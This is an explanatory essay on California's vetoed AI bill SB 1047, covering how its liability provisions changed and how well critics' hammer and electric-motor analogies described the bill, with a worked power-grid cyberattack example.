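# The Hammer and Electric-Motor Analogies in the Debate over California's SB 1047

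## What would SB 1047 have required of AI developers?

Senate Bill 1047 would have regulated the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. The California legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Under its final text, a company that trained such a model would have had to take reasonable care that the model did not cause or materially enable a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Opponents argued that this put the burden on the wrong party, because nobody holds the maker of a hammer or an electric motor responsible for what other people do with it. Whether that comparison is fair depends partly on what the bill would have held developers responsible for, which legislators changed several times between February and August.

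### Models, developers and fault

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many different tasks, most of which its developer did not choose. ChatGPT runs on such models. They consist largely of weights, numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how a model turns an input into an output. The same weights can draft a contract, explain a chemistry problem or find a bug in a program, and nobody lists in advance everything the finished model will be able to do. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that the computers perform. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearing that April, named OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as frontier models of the day. The bill's author told the committee that the largest training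 runs so far had probably used about 10^25 operations.

SB 1047 put its main duties on the developer, the company that trains a model. Another firm may pay for access to the model and build an application on it, such as a service that answers tenants' questions about their leases, and the tenant who types in a question is the user. The developer decides what goes into training, which tests to run and whether to release the model. The application builder decides what the product is for and who gets an account, and only the user knows what he means to do with the answer. The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) left out "an application developer using sourced models, or an end-user". The final version dropped that list and defined the developer as whoever initially trains a model above the bill's size threshold, or fine-tunes one on a large enough scale.

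Users reach a hosted model only through servers run by the developer or its partners, so the developer can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Openness also lets outside experts examine how the model works. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis, weighed that benefit against how easily people can use such models to make deepfake pornography or propaganda. Open-weight developers were especially alarmed by the bill's requirement that a developer be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final text limited this duty to copies that the developer controlled, which excluded downloaded copies.

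Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, which shifts its weights and changes its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge notes in its house style, and a criminal might fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing his requests. Fine-tuning takes very little computing. The Assembly committee illustrated this with leaked figures for GPT-4, which it warned might not be entirely reliable. According to those figures, the original training used about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas OpenAI reported that behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, someone can start to change a model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth of the amount of data used to train it originally.

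The last distinction is between negligence and strict liability. Under negligence law, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take. California already applies this rule generally. As the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, section 1714(a) of the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose a chemical company's tank leaks into a neighbour's well. Under negligence, the neighbour has to show that the company should have inspected the tank more often or built it better. Under strict liability, he has to show only that the leak came from the tank and spoiled his water.

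### From introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

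Lawmakers amended the bill several times as resistance grew in the Assembly. By early June, Wiener had limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that some supporters of regulation thought this weakened the bill. The privacy committee then rewrote much of the operative language. The amendments that matter most for liability came in mid-August. According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), they removed the criminal penalties for perjury, abolished a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Several of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. SC Magazine quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm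 Andreessen Horowitz and a leading opponent of the bill, calling the amendments "window dressing".

The Assembly approved the bill on August 28. Ghaffary (2024) reported the count that evening in Bloomberg as 41–9, but the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48–16. The lower figures may be an early tally. The Senate agreed to the amended text 30–9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

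### The spring text: hazardous capability and reasonable assurance

The version of April 16 shows the early design well, although the Senate voted on a slightly later text. It applied to "covered models", which at that stage meant any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model likely to perform as well as one of that size. Its central term was "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if someone could use it to enable any of four kinds of harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The harms were:

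- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage or more
- damage on the same scale by a model that acted on its own in ways that would be criminal in a human
- other threats of comparable severity

The early bill based developers' duties on what a model could do, whether or not anyone had yet used it that way. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

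Before training a model, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. It had to certify the basis for that claim to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not honestly claim the exemption had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would neither produce a model with a hazardous capability nor enable others to derive one from its model, or else that its safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". Every year the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance, again under penalty of perjury.

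The industry coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that it has not yet trained. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied, correctly on the text, that the bill did not require a finding of safety before training, and that a developer that could not make one could still go ahead with the protocol in place. The coalition had a better point about the bill's wording, which the committee partly conceded. So many definitions depended on what was "reasonable" that a developer might struggle to know what it had to do. "Reasonable assurance" was a particular worry because assurance, unlike care, describes how sure a developer can be of a result rather than how it behaves. A company might behave impeccably and still be unable to give much assurance about a technology that surprises the people who build it.

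The June rewrite also addressed a flaw in the phrase "significantly more difficult". Wiener and the sponsors had meant the phrase to exclude information that anyone could find online, but the privacy committee pointed out that it might also exclude a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee therefore replaced the general test with a narrower exclusion for public information and reframed the whole bill around the harms themselves.

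### The final text: critical harm and reasonable care

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which reached the governor, defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount. The bill replaced the term "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and kept the four categories of harm, with tighter wording. The cyberattack category now required mass casualties or $500 million of damage from "a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack on critical infrastructure, so general advice about hacking would not have been enough.

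SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" so that a model, and copies derived from it, would not cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of its doing so. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks, though none of these factors was conclusive. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, apparently written by the bill's supporters, argues that the bill added little to developers' existing liability because ordinary tort law already required reasonable care of everyone. That is fair about the standard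 of care, but it leaves out the bill's new requirements that developers publish a safety protocol, undergo a yearly independent audit from 2026, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

Developers still had to submit a signed statement of compliance each year, but no longer under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages, punitive damages, an injunction and civil penalties. The civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. The enrolled text allowed them only where a violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", so the state could no longer collect them for carelessness alone, as it could have under the April text. The clause on injunctions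 had no such condition. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported that the state could now sue over negligent safety practices only after a catastrophe.

Three exclusions narrowed the definition of critical harm. The first covered harm from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. If a model repeated a recipe that any search engine would turn up, its developer would not be responsible for the resulting harm. The word "ordinary" limits the exclusion, since a specialist with access to a research library can find information that an ordinary person cannot. The privacy committee, which drafted the first version of this exclusion, admitted that it was imperfect. For example, it would protect a developer even if the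 information online had come from another advanced AI.

The exclusion for other software applied to harm done by a covered model in combination with other programs, if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm. For example, a gang might buy finished malware and use a covered model only to translate the program's menus into Spanish. The malware would have done the same damage without the model. The third exclusion applied to any harm that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The *Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to treat this largely as a question of but-for cause, meaning whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

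The bill's rules on who was responsible for a model altered by someone else changed several times. In the April text, the original developer's duties extended to all modified copies, however extensive the changes. By June, the bill set a limit at fine-tuning that used 25 percent of the computing power of the original training, which the committee replaced with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would still have remained responsible through later training almost a third as large as the minimum for a covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. The August amendments added a cost condition, so that a firm would have become the developer of a new covered model only if it fine-tuned an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Anyone who spent less would have had no duties, and the *SB 1047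 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on the campaign site for the bill, stressed that no agency could change the threshold. The condition helped start-ups but left the original developer responsible for more of what others did to its model, although the developer now had to take only reasonable care.

The enrolled text appears to contain a drafting error here. It should have classed every copy fine-tuned below the threshold as a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer must take care. But the clause describes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, that clause excludes a copy fine-tuned for $5,000. The *Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified copy as a derivative, and a court would probably have tried to reach the same result. In any case, the developer's tests had to assess the risks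 of later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning.

### One cyberattack under both texts

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million, and offers it to the public. A criminal uses it to break into the control systems of a regional power grid, burning out transformers and causing $600 million in damage. The model is a covered model under both versions of the bill, the grid is critical infrastructure, and the loss is above $500 million. The state would have to prove more than these facts to win under either version.

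Under the April text, the Attorney General would have had to show that the model had a hazardous capability, meaning that an attack on this scale would have been significantly more difficult without a covered model. The attack itself would be good evidence, but the company could reply that a skilled team with ordinary hacking tools could have done the same. The state would also have had to prove a breach of duty. If the company had claimed the exemption, the state would have had to show that the claim was unreasonable because it ignored a foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified it. If the company had written a protocol instead, the state would have had to show that the protocol did not provide reasonable assurance, that the safeguards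 were not reasonable, or that the company released the model despite an unreasonable risk. The state could have sought a penalty on any of these grounds even before the criminal attacked the grid. An officer who knowingly certified something false would have risked prosecution for perjury.

The enrolled text would have changed both the order and the weight of proof. The state would first have had to prove that the model carried out the attack or supplied precise instructions for it. If the criminal had used the model only to tidy up his emails, the case would have ended there. The company would then have turned to the exclusions, searching public manuals and security forums for the same instructions and arguing that the criminal's other software was mainly responsible for the attack. It might also have argued that a rival's model would have helped him just as well. It is hard to predict how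 a court would have treated that last argument, because the *Section-By-Section Summary*'s but-for test favours the company, while the words "materially enabled" can cover help that was important but not indispensable.

The state would also have had to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. For example, the company might have skipped cyberattack tests that its competitors ran, or released the model even though its own staff had found that users could easily get around the safeguards. A company that had tested thoroughly, followed its protocol and matched its rivals' best practice would have had a strong defence, even if the damage came to $600 million. For a penalty based on the damage, the violation itself had to have caused the harm. If the company's only violation was filing its compliance statement late, the state could not have based a penalty on the burnt-out transformers,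 because the late filing did not cause that damage. The penalty for a first violation could not exceed a tenth of the computing cost, or $15 million in this case. The company's larger exposure was to damages, which the bill did not cap.

Small changes to the facts would have changed the case considerably. If the victim had been a film studio instead of a power grid, the cyberattack heading would not have applied, and the state would have had to argue that the model had acted with limited human oversight or that the harm was comparably grave. If the model had been open-weight and the criminal had fine-tuned his own copy for a few thousand dollars, the original developer would still have had to explain what it did to guard against that, subject to the uncertainty over derivatives. If the criminal had instead used a version that a security firm had fine-tuned for hacking, using $12 million and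 4 × 10^25 operations, the firm would also have been a developer, with the same duty of reasonable care and answerable to the same Attorney General.

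## Who compared AI models with hammers and electric motors, and what did they claim?

In the power-grid example, a criminal carries out the attack, but the company that trained the model he used may have to pay for the damage. Many opponents of SB 1047 thought this was unfair in principle, and to explain why, they compared models with ordinary things that people sometimes use to do harm. The best-known comparison, with an electric motor, comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the research group Google Brain and the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. A less prominent critic later compared models with hammers.

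### Andrew Ng's electric motor

Ng published *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) as an open letter in June, when the bill had passed the Senate and was before the Assembly. He began by distinguishing technologies, which people can apply in many ways, from applications, which use a technology to serve particular customers. An electric motor is a technology whose applications include blenders, electric vehicles, dialysis machines and guided bombs.

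Ng then asked his readers to imagine a law under which "if anyone uses a motor in a harmful way, the motor manufacturer is liable". He predicted that manufacturers would go out of business or sell only motors too small to be very useful. There might be fewer guided bombs, but there would also be no blenders or dialysis machines. He thought regulators should instead examine the blender, whose risks they can assess sensibly, and should ban some classes of application outright, such as certain munitions.

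Ng relied on two further claims to extend the argument from motors to AI models. The first was that "safety is a property of applications, not a property of technologies (or models)", which he credited to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. The second was that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt for harmful uses. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove the training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests, and users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the safeguards of hosted models.

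He returned to the electric motor in an essay for TIME in late August, after the Assembly vote. He repeated the examples of the blender, the vehicle, the dialysis machine and the bomb. He added that a computer maker cannot guarantee that no cybercriminal will use its machines to hack into a bank, nor a pencil maker that nobody will write illegal speech with its pencils. He stated his main claim more cautiously than in June, writing that the safety of a general-purpose technology "depends much more on its downstream application than on the technology itself". "Much more" allows for some danger in the technology itself, and if a model can be dangerous in itself, there may be some point in testing it.

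Ng supported some regulation of AI. In TIME he welcomed the Defiance Act, a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography that the US Senate had passed unanimously in July, and the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on fake product reviews. Both address particular uses of AI, which is what he thought the law should do.

### Computers, word processors and cars

The idea of regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself predates SB 1047, as does the comparison with simple tools. In 2021 Yann LeCun, who led AI development at Facebook, told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In December 2023, two months before Senator Wiener introduced the bill, johnswentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application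 To AI)*, replied to a commenter who had written that making cars, ladders, knives or printing presses robust to misuse "is not the manufacturer's job".

Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, called an AI model a "general-purpose tool" in an April 2024 email about SB 1047, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024). He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple if they had had to guarantee, "with potential jail time on the line", that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. On April 29, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard told the bill's authors in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that a model was general-purpose software, like a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. He argued that if the law made the creators of such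 tools liable, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" would be able to create them.

Ball also used a car analogy. In an Orange County Register article, he imagined a hacker who writes all his own malicious code but asks a model for a well-written email, which he uses to trick staff at a water treatment plant into giving up their passwords. He wrote that investigating the model's developer for perjury would be "like prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist". The trade group Chamber of Progress quoted the passage on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

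By August, Ball had a more careful version of the comparison. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he asked readers to imagine a similar bill in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, that made the manufacturer legally responsible for "any major harm accomplished using a computer". He was sure such a bill would have left the computer industry worse off. But he added, "Maybe AI is nothing like the computer as a technology." Models might become so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing was "wildly irresponsible", and a rich company might release one anyway. In that case, he wrote, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He did not think the world had reached that point, but promised to change his mind if the evidence changed. Ball's comparison therefore depends on how dangerous models are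 at a given time, and new evidence could undermine it. A more powerful model would not by itself refute Ng's June argument, which is about what kind of thing a model is.

### The hammer

Jerry Hildenbrand, a senior editor at the technology site Android Central, used the hammer analogy in *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better*, a column he wrote shortly after the Assembly vote. "Stanley is not responsible for assault committed with a hammer," he wrote. He said the same of Apple and crimes committed with a MacBook, and of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson. He thought the law should punish people who get around a model's safeguards, not "the minds that developed the software".

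Hildenbrand nevertheless liked parts of the bill. He thought it was a great idea to force companies to adopt reasonable security protections and have a way to shut a model down remotely, and he wrote that AI companies "should do their best" to stop their users from breaking the law. Doing one's best is at least as demanding as taking reasonable care. He objected to making companies liable when they fell short, and to the bill's vague definitions of harm.

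The leading critics rarely mentioned hammers in their writing. The chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a fourteen-page letter on August 2 that mentions neither a hammer nor a motor. Its closest analogy is to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone, but that comparison concerns where to set a threshold. The letter's underlying argument is still close to Ng's. Federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or to carry out large cyberattacks, so the firm saw little benefit in a law aimed at the technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct". Lovely (2024) quoted LeCun in The Nation asking whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". Fortune (2024) reported that Ng, LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li made the same general complaint,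 that the bill focused on models rather than on how people use them.

Comparisons with simple tools were more popular with columnists and in comment threads. Readers of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, for example, argued about whether AI was like a knife, which can cut bread or kill someone, or more like nuclear technology. Opponents of the bill shared Ng's electric-motor analogy more widely. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* reprinted his whole passage to argue that Congress should override state bills such as SB 1047 and clearly separate the liability of users from that of researchers.

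### A finished tool and a part

The hammer and motor analogies put responsibility in different places, though people often treat them as the same argument. Hildenbrand's hammer is a finished tool, and no other business comes between Stanley, its maker, and an attacker who hits someone with it. If Stanley is not to blame, only the attacker is left. Ng's motor is a part, and it does nothing useful or harmful until someone builds it into something. If a blender cuts off a cook's finger, the motor maker can point to the blender company, which chose the blades, the guard and the switch. Ng's argument therefore leaves another business for the law to regulate.

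The right comparison for an AI model depends on how people access it. If a firm pays for access to a model and uses it to build a service for tenants, the model is like a motor and the firm is like the blender company. If a criminal types his questions into ChatGPT, OpenAI has made both the model and the product, so it cannot shift responsibility to another company. By Ng's own reasoning, regulators should look closely at ChatGPT because it is an application. The hammer fits the criminal's direct use better, but it doesn't support the claim that safety depends on the application, because nobody has built an application from the hammer.

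The guided bomb on Ng's list is harder to regulate as an application than the blender. A blender company is a lawful business that inspectors can visit. A terrorist who builds a bomb is both the maker of the application and the wrongdoer, and he will not submit his design for approval. The same is true of someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it at home to attack a power grid. Regulating applications works best when a legitimate company makes them, and SB 1047 mostly addressed other cases.

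Ng used both kinds of comparison in TIME, where his examples included computers and pencils, which are finished tools. The table lists the main comparisons by date because the bill's wording changed between April and August.

| Date in 2024 | Source | Compared with | Finished tool or part | Standard in the bill at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Ball in Marginal Revolution | Early Apple computers | Finished tool | Reasonable assurance |
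| April 29 | Howard | Word processor, calculator, web browser | Finished tool | Reasonable assurance |
| June | Ng in *Blenders Versus Bombs* | Electric motor | Part | Reasonable assurance |
| August | Ball in Hyperdimensional | The 1984 Macintosh | Finished tool | Reasonable care |
| Late August | Ng in TIME | Electric motor, computer, pencil | Both | Reasonable care |
| After the Assembly vote | Hildenbrand in Android Central | Hammer, MacBook, gun | Finished tool | Reasonable care |

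In a July interview, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) told Wiener that some objections seemed to misunderstand tort law, such as the complaint that the bill was "like making the makers of engines liable for car accidents". "And they are," Wiener replied, explaining that if an engine's design contributes to a crash, the victim can sue the engine maker and has to prove that it was negligent. This is a good answer to the claim that makers of parts are never liable, but it does not address Ng's example, because the motor in Ng's bomb is not badly designed and works exactly as its maker intended. To extend his answer to that example, Wiener would have had to argue that a model that readily helps people attack a power grid is badly designed.

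### The argument in five premises

No critic set the argument out formally, but Ng's two texts contain all of it, and the other critics use parts of it. It has five premises:

1. The technology is general. People can use it for a great many purposes, and most of those purposes are not the maker's choice.
2. The maker cannot know how people will use it and cannot control what they do.
3. Whether the technology is safe is settled in the application.
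4. Good uses far outnumber bad ones.
5. If the law made makers liable for the bad uses, they would withdraw the product or cripple it.

Critics drew two conclusions from these premises without always separating them. The narrower one is that a developer should not have to pay when someone else misuses its model. The broader one is that the law should not regulate models at all, only applications and the people who misuse models. If all five premises hold, the narrower conclusion is hard to reject. Liability would make the developer pay for harm that it could not foresee or prevent and that resulted from someone else's design or crime, and the public would lose a useful product.

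The first two premises are about fairness, and they are stronger against strict liability than against negligence. Under a reasonable-care rule, a developer that could not have foreseen or prevented a misuse has not been careless and should win its case. Critics who use these premises against the final bill therefore also need to argue, as some did, that juries would get such cases wrong, or that defending them would be ruinously expensive even for developers that won.

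The broader conclusion depends mainly on the third premise. If nobody can learn anything about a model's safety by examining it, then a law requiring developers to test their models is pointless. But this follows only if the premise is as strong as Ng made it in June. If safety only "depends much more" on the application, as he wrote in August, developers might still learn something about safety by testing the model.

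The fourth premise is about the number of uses, not how much good or harm each one does, and a legislature worried about mass casualties would want to know both. The fifth depends on how heavy the liability is. The manufacturer in Ng's imagined law pays for everything from a cut finger to a bombed building, so it would plausibly go out of business. It is less obvious that a developer worth billions of dollars would stop releasing models because it might have to pay for a short list of catastrophes that its own carelessness had helped to cause. The premise applies better to the small developers Howard worried about, since they have less money for lawyers, although the bill's $100 million threshold already excluded most of them.

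Even if all five premises are true, they are not arguments against every part of the bill. The final text also required developers to protect their models against theft and to publish a safety protocol. A law could require a motor factory to lock its doors and publish its test procedures without making it liable for bombs that use its motors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought transparency was the main thing the bill added to existing law. Someone convinced by the motor comparison would have a good reason to remove the liability clauses, but would need a separate argument against the publication and security requirements.

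### How well the comparisons described the bill

The law that Ng imagined in June was much harsher than the bill then before the Assembly. His law would make a motor maker liable whenever anyone did harm with a motor. Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of its own duties. A writer for the legal site Lawfare, who wanted a tougher bill, complained that it made developers liable "only when they fail to adopt specific precautionary measures". The harm also had to be catastrophic, which Ng acknowledged by mentioning the $500 million figure, and significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. A similar law for motors would have covered only an exceptional motor that made guided bombs much easier to build, not the motors in blenders, which a bomb maker could easily replace with something else.

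Ng had a stronger case against the wording of the early duties. The April 8 version required developers to put in place reasonable safeguards to "prevent an individual from being able to use the hazardous capabilities" of a model to cause a critical harm. The word "reasonable" softened this duty, but the result still depended on what other people did, so an anxious developer could read it as requiring something close to a guarantee. The same version also required safeguards that would, as far as reasonably possible, allow investigators to trace a critical harm to the user responsible. The bill was not meant to make developers take the blame in place of criminals.

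Ball's claim in April that developers would have to "guarantee" their models' safety under penalty of perjury was further from the bill's text. Under the California Legislature's April 8 version, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train its model with a safety protocol in place. A developer that wrongly ruled one out in good faith would still have complied if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements. A redline from later that month, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaced the term "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption" and changed "require" to "authorize", which made it clearer that developers could choose whether to claim the exemption. Chamber of Progress nonetheless told readers that anyone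 developing a covered model had to affirm that it had no hazardous capability, when only developers that wanted the exemption had to do so.

Ball's phishing email was a poor example even under the spring text. A criminal who writes poor English can get help from a friend, a translator or a much weaker model, so the email would hardly have made the attack significantly easier. The damage would also have had to reach $500 million. A prosecutor could have charged the developer with perjury only over a false statement in its own certification, which did not include the hacker's email. The Ford comparison fails because nobody was proposing to punish developers for crimes their users committed.

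By late August, SB 1047 resembled the imagined laws even less. Ball's Macintosh law covered only "major" harms, but it held Apple responsible for them even if Apple had not been careless, whereas the amended SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care. Ng conceded in TIME that some amendments had made the bill "less bad", naming the removal of criminal perjury and the new dollar thresholds. He did not mention the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, the amendment that most distinguished the bill from his imagined motor law.

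Pirate Wires (2024) complained on August 21 that the bill would hold developers liable for major crimes committed "by third parties beyond the developers' direct control". This part of the criticism leaves out the need to prove carelessness, but it was still true that a developer could have had to pay after a stranger's crime. Anyone who thinks that only the criminal should ever pay had reason to oppose the final bill as well as the first draft.

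Ball made a more practical objection to the amended text. On his reading of Anthropic's proposals, a developer's liability would have depended largely on how its safety plan compared with its rivals' plans. The final bill made the plan only one of several factors for a court to consider. He feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", because a jury might well decide after a disaster that no plan had been good enough. Under the text itself, liability depended on whether the developer had acted reasonably, so his objection rested on a prediction about juries. But hindsight affects all kinds of negligence cases, and a developer would have some reason to fear it after a catastrophe that killed hundreds of people.

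Wiener argued that developers already faced this risk. He told Piper that anyone can sue a careless developer under existing law, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and that he had rejected strict liability. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often prevent negligence claims for purely financial loss, and that existing law has nothing like the bill's penalties or its power to order the deletion of a model. The firm was right about the penalties, but its point about contracts is weaker for the disasters the bill targeted, because most people injured in an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer.

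### Misstatements and real ambiguities

Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed four things in the bill that opponents had misdescribed: how sure developers had to be that their models were safe, what perjury meant, which models developers had to be able to shut down, and which developers the bill covered.

Critics wrote that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, a claim that bears directly on the electric-motor analogy. Chamber of Progress claimed that developers would have to imagine "every conceivable negative outcome". Ng and Howard made the same assumption when they objected that no maker can guarantee how people will use its product. But the bill required reasonable assurance, and by the summer it stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical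 certainty". Brookings quoted that sentence to show that critics had exaggerated. Andreessen Horowitz quoted it to show that the bill was vague, because it told developers only what reasonable assurance was not. The bill did not demand a guarantee, but a developer reading it in July could not have been sure how much less would be enough.

The start-up investor Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings answered that in California a person commits perjury only by stating something they know to be false. Andreessen Horowitz largely accepted this but argued that company officers would be swearing to guesses about remote risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of. That is a reasonable complaint about the July text, since the state would have learned little from a certificate that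 listed every imaginable danger.

The critics had a stronger case against the shutdown requirement. The July version of the bill limited this duty to copies "controlled by a developer" for derivatives, but not for covered models themselves. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out, and Brookings agreed that the wording could have caused confusion. Lawmakers added the missing words in August.

Andreessen Horowitz was less accurate about who the bill covered. It claimed in its letter that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but it did set a minimum amount of computing that very few firms could have reached, 3 × 10^25 operations, which the firm quoted in the letter's next paragraph. The firm also argued that many start-ups would cross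 the $100 million line because they had raised more than that from investors, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on training one model.

Brookings accepted that the disagreement over whether to regulate models or their uses was genuine, and it considered the May version's treatment of altered models a real problem. Under that version, open-weight developers could have remained responsible for a model that other people had rebuilt, which was the closest the bill came to the motor law in Ng's analogy.

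Ng made the vagueness argument most fully in July, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), a letter about open source. The bill now asked developers to certify what critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and to take precautions against misuse that were "appropriate in light of the risks". Ng objected that leading researchers disagreed about both. He warned that a team might release a model with safeguards it sincerely thought reasonable, and that a few years later an aggressive prosecutor might persuade a jury that, in hindsight, they were not. He added that a senior lawyer in the California government had told him the bill was hard to understand.

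This objection is more persuasive than the motor analogy because it addresses what the bill required. It is also hard to reconcile with that analogy. Ng's imaginary manufacturer is liable whether or not it was careful, so it has no reason to worry about how a jury will judge its precautions. The developers in his July letter worry about juries because SB 1047 was supposed to protect careful developers from liability, and they could not tell how careful they had to be.

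## What do makers of tools and parts answer for when someone misuses them?

Hildenbrand's claim that Stanley is not responsible for an assault with a hammer is about American law as well as fairness, and he was right about the hammer. A victim who sued Stanley would almost certainly lose. But toolmakers are not exempt from responsibility for other people's crimes. Judges look at how the maker designed the product and whether it should have expected the misuse, so a maker that would win a case over a hammer could lose one over another product. If toolmakers were exempt, SB 1047 would have treated AI developers worse than other manufacturers.

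### Defective designs and foreseeable misuse

A person hurt by a product can usually sue its maker for negligence or under strict liability, which requires showing that the product was defective. A defect can be a manufacturing mistake, a missing warning or a bad design, but cases about misuse mostly concern design. A hammer is defectively designed if its head flies off in normal use, but not merely because it can break a skull, since a hammer too soft to hurt anyone would not drive nails. Judges and juries commonly weigh a design's danger against its usefulness and consider whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost.

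After the veto, Dean Ball, who had compared SB 1047 to a law against the early Macintosh, published *How Should AI Liability Work?* in Hyperdimensional in 2025. The essay describes how American judges and scholars expanded manufacturers' liability in the mid-twentieth century. Before then, injured buyers had depended mostly on contracts they had little power to negotiate. Reformers such as Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court hoped that strict liability would make companies compete on safety. Ball thinks the results were terrible, and he blames the change for driving vaccine makers out of the market and making insurance almost unaffordable for day-care centres. He cites the case of a California groundskeeper who was soaked in the weedkiller Roundup and later developed cancer. A jury awarded the man $289 million, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered the product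 an unlikely carcinogen, and appeals reduced the sum to $21 million.

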